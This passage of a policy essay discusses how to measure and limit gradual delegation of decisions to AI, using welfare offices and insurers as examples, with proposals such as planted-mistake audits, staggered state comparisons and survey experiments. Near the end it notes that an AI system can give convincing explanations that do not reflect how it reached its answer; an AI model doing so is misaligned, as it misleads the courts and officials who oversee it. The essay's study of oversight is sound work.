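Some of these rises are impossible because the average starts at 0.50 and can't go above 1. With a high enough weight, no licensing effect could outweigh the ban. People who agree about how a ban changes behaviour could therefore disagree about whether it helps if they choose different weights.

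The weight should depend partly on whether people can undo a mistake. A ban on machines launching nuclear weapons might therefore be given a weight in the thousands, while a ban on automated refusals, which an office can reverse, might be given one not far above 1.

But losses of control below the line can also become permanent, for example if nobody is left who can assess a claim. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether there are tipping points beyond which human influence is critically compromised. If there were one at an average of 0.60, a rise from 0.59 to 0.61 would matter far more than a rise from 0.50 to 0.52, but adding up scores counts the two rises equally.

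Delegation that a ban still allows can rise without anyone changing their mind about AI, because resources can move to whatever the rule permits. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an example from inside the company. In August 2026, new security rules restricted where staff could run its Astra model. The following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures cover one week and measure computing power, not control. Still, a vendor that can no longer sell automated refusals might likewise move its engineers to work on recommendations.

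### What to measure

The scores in the model are hard to measure, though anyone can make them up. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) treats an AI system's authority as its weight in an average. If the AI recommends paying a claimant $600 a month, the office's own method gives $400, and the office pays $500, the AI's weight is 0.5. This measure doesn't work for a single yes-or-no decision. It also requires the office to keep a method that doesn't depend on the AI, which it may lose as it delegates more.

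Kulveit and colleagues suggest indicators for whole societies. They would track AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, how much money AI systems spend unsupervised, and how much widely consumed content people still create. They would also track how complex legislation is, as a sign of whether people can still understand it. These indicators could reveal a broad loss of human influence, but they are too general to show the effect of one ban.

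Measures for a single organisation are more useful here. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 for companies that use AI to develop AI, and several would suit a welfare office. One is to survey staff after each major decision about whether AI drew up the options and whether people adopted its recommendation with little change. Staff might understate AI's role to protect their reputations. Another is a list of what AI may do without approval, which is easy to keep but records only formal control.

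The rate at which officers overrule the AI is an ambiguous measure. If they overrule 2% of recommendations, they may be rubber-stamping, or the AI may be right 98% of the time. To tell the difference, the office could plant 100 files with deliberately wrong recommendations and correct any that officers miss before a letter goes out. If officers catch three of them rather than 80, they are not examining the files. Airports test luggage screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to their X-ray screens.

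Time per review is also easy to misread. The French article *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code* describes a study in which AI coding agents nearly doubled the number of code review requests, and review delays rose by 49%. A longer delay may only mean that the queue is longer. The minutes an officer spends with a file open don't show how hard she is thinking either, so the planted mistakes are a better test.

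AI companies have begun to publish figures on their own delegation. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code by October 2026, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found that people remained involved as AI took over parts of its research. OpenAI found that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

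Like the word "solely" in data-protection law, these figures don't distinguish between large and small human contributions. The 88% could include both an engineer who redesigned a change and one who typed a single sentence of instructions. The figure could stay at 88% for three years while engineers contributed less and less to each change, which is the trend that matters here.

Outsiders may also be unable to publish what they find. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could report sensitive figures confidentially to governments, perhaps for publication as industry-wide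 totals.

Even good measurements of delegation need a comparison. *Who's in Charge?* analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that users might form false beliefs or hand over decisions that should reflect their own values. Severe forms were rare, and even the most common appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In separate data from user feedback, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't say why, partly because different people may have started submitting feedback. Users also rated these conversations more highly than average, so satisfaction is a poor measure of whether they have kept control.

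### Comparing states that adopt a ban at different dates

American states have restricted AI decisions on medical claims at different times, and more may follow. Researchers could compare insurers in states that have a ban to those in states that don't yet. They would sample claims from at least two years before each ban to several years after it. For each insurer, they would record how often the AI's recommendation stands, how long doctors spend on a file and how many planted mistakes they catch. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that long-term studies of this kind might reveal a loss of control before its worst effects occur.

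Suppose AI effectively settles 40% of the claims that doctors sign in both groups of states. Three years later, it settles 52% in the states without a ban. If it settles 60% in the states with one, the ban has added 8 percentage points, which favours the licensing view. If it settles 45%, the ban has prevented 7 points of the rise, which favours the restraining view. If it settles 52% in both groups, either competition decided the outcome or the two effects cancelled out.

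This comparison could be misleading because states that adopt a ban may already be warier of AI, so researchers should check that both groups were changing at the same rate before the ban. A ban also changes which claims doctors sign. Suppose doctors sign 900 of every 1,000 claims, with AI settling 360 of those (40%), and AI decides the other 100 alone. After the ban, doctors sign all 1,000 but barely look at the extra 100, and AI settles 90 of them. AI now settles 450 of the 1,000 signed claims (45%), although doctors treat the original 900 as they did before. Researchers should therefore follow the types of claim that doctors already signed before the ban.

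National insurers create another problem. If a company changes its software everywhere because of a California law, insurers in Nevada will look much like those in California, and researchers comparing the two states will wrongly conclude that the law did nothing. A comparison within one state could help. Many large American employers pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire an insurer only to process them, and federal law exempts these plans from most state insurance rules. The same insurer may therefore handle some claims that the ban covers and others that it doesn't.

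When states adopt bans at different times, the standard statistical method for estimating the bans' effect partly compares late adopters with early ones, as the economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed in 2021. If a ban's licensing effect grows each year, delegation will still be rising in the early states when the late states adopt their bans. The late states' bans will then seem to increase delegation less than they really do, or even to reduce it. Comparing each state only with states that have not yet adopted a ban avoids this bias.

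The number of states limits what the study could show. Suppose ten states adopt a ban and forty don't, and the change in AI's share typically varies by 5 points between states for unrelated reasons. The margin of error would be about 3.5 points either way. The study could detect the 10-point rise that would cancel a ban on decisions with fifty times the usual weight, but not the 0.2-point rise that would cancel a ban on ordinary decisions. Counting claims might therefore never settle the dispute over ordinary decisions.

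### Telling only some people about a ban

A survey experiment could isolate a ban's effect on attitudes. All participants would read about a welfare office in an invented country, where an officer signs each of an AI's refusals of claims after nine seconds. Half of them, chosen at random, would also read that the law forbids AI from refusing claims on its own. The other half would instead read an equally long sentence about the office's opening hours. All participants would then rate the officer's conduct from −1 (very inappropriate) to +1 (very appropriate). Existing experiments on legal limits lack this comparison.

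| View | Result in the state comparison | Result in the survey experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Restraining | AI gains control more slowly in states with a ban | People who read about the ban rate the officer lower |
| Licensing | AI gains control faster in states with a ban | People who read about the ban rate the officer higher |
| Competition | AI gains control equally fast in both | Ratings may move either way, but practice doesn't follow |

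If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.6, the experiment would need about 1,130 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1. An average difference near zero would still be hard to interpret, because people who read the ban in opposite ways could change their ratings in opposite directions, and the changes could cancel out. The survey should therefore ask participants what they think the law is for, after they have rated the officer.

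Reading about a ban might also make people think about the dangers of AI, even if the ban never became law. To test this, a third group could read that campaigners want a ban but parliament hasn't passed one. If this group rates the officer as low as the group that read about the ban, then passing the ban had no further effect on the ratings.

The experiment should include the public as well as benefits managers and software vendors, who decide how much to delegate. It could also give managers a budget and ask how many officers they would keep, because people may disapprove of a practice and adopt it anyway. But no survey would detect a political bargain like Kennedy's promise of more underground tests. To find such bargains, researchers would have to read what else legislators agreed to when they passed each ban.

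### Laws that might do better than a single line

A legislature could state its reason in the law, such as that a person must be able to explain each refusal and answer for it. This would discourage people from inferring that a signature is enough. In the worked example, if the stated reason lowered the average across the other 980 kinds of decision by 0.005, the total would fall by 4.9, more than twice the ban's direct effect. Adding a group to the survey experiment would be a cheap way to test whether stating the reason has this effect.

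The law could also require offices to show that their reviews are real. For example, an office might have to publish what share of planted mistakes its officers catch, and stop using AI recommendations if they catch fewer than 80%. If this lowered the twenty extreme scores to 0.4 instead of 0.9, the direct benefit would be six times as large. But a more burdensome rule would give offices more reason to evade it, and they might teach officers to spot the planted files. Inspectors would therefore have to choose the files themselves and keep them secret.

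A fixed ban brings its benefit of 2 once, but a licensing effect could keep growing. If that effect added 0.001 a year to the average of the other 980, it would cancel the ban's benefit in about two years. A law could instead tighten its limit over time, allowing each officer to sign 200 refusals a day at first, then 100, then 50. Offices that expected the later limits would have less reason to invest in software designed for the loosest one. But a later parliament could cancel the next reduction, and vendors would know when to lobby for that.

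Dixon would have an organisation continually adjust how much weight it gives the AI's recommendations, with no fixed line. The weight would depend on evidence of the AI's reliability and on how serious a mistake would be, not on the AI's stated confidence. In Dixon's simulations, this approach performed best overall when the AI was fragile, improving or already good. When the AI was persistently poor, a simpler rule that moved quickly back to the organisation's own method did better. Adjusting the weight continually is a sensible way to avoid bad decisions, but it would do little to slow gradual disempowerment. If the AI keeps improving, its weight keeps rising, and the organisation hands over more control with good reason at each step.

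#### Lessons from administrative law

Legislatures have long delegated power to agencies that know more than they do and may not share their aims. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws on the American law that controls such agencies to discuss using AI to help govern AI, for example by proposing when a company must test a model for dangerous abilities. Its lessons could apply more widely.

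Under American law, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be especially explicit when it delegates a question of major importance. Caputo suggests that people should similarly delegate to AI only for specific, limited purposes. Some matters, such as the military use of autonomous AI, might be off limits or need close human direction. This approach keeps a firm limit on delegating the gravest decisions and also sets conditions on delegating less serious ones. A welfare office would have to say what it was delegating and why before it let AI recommend refusing benefits, so it could not gradually come to depend on AI without anyone having decided that it should.

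Agencies must also give their true reasons, not plausible ones they made up later. Under American "hard look" review, judges can check whether an agency explained its decision and considered all the evidence, even if they can't tell whether the decision was right. Agencies usually also have to publish proposed rules and consider the public's comments. For the welfare office, that would let claimants point out problems that neither officials nor the vendor knew about.

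Caputo hopes that research into how AI systems work will eventually make their reasons easier to check than those of human officials. For now, an AI system can give a convincing explanation that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer, which the rule on true reasons is meant to prevent. A court would need evidence beyond the explanation, such as whether changing an irrelevant detail in the file changes the outcome.

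Caputo calls the analysis preliminary and offers no exact rules for deciding when to delegate. The American record also suggests that requiring a stated principle may restrain delegation very little. The Supreme Court has not struck down a law for lacking an intelligible principle since 1935, and it has accepted instructions as broad as regulating "in the public interest". If judges were equally lenient with a welfare office, a stated principle such as "to process claims efficiently and fairly" might be enough to justify letting AI recommend every outcome.
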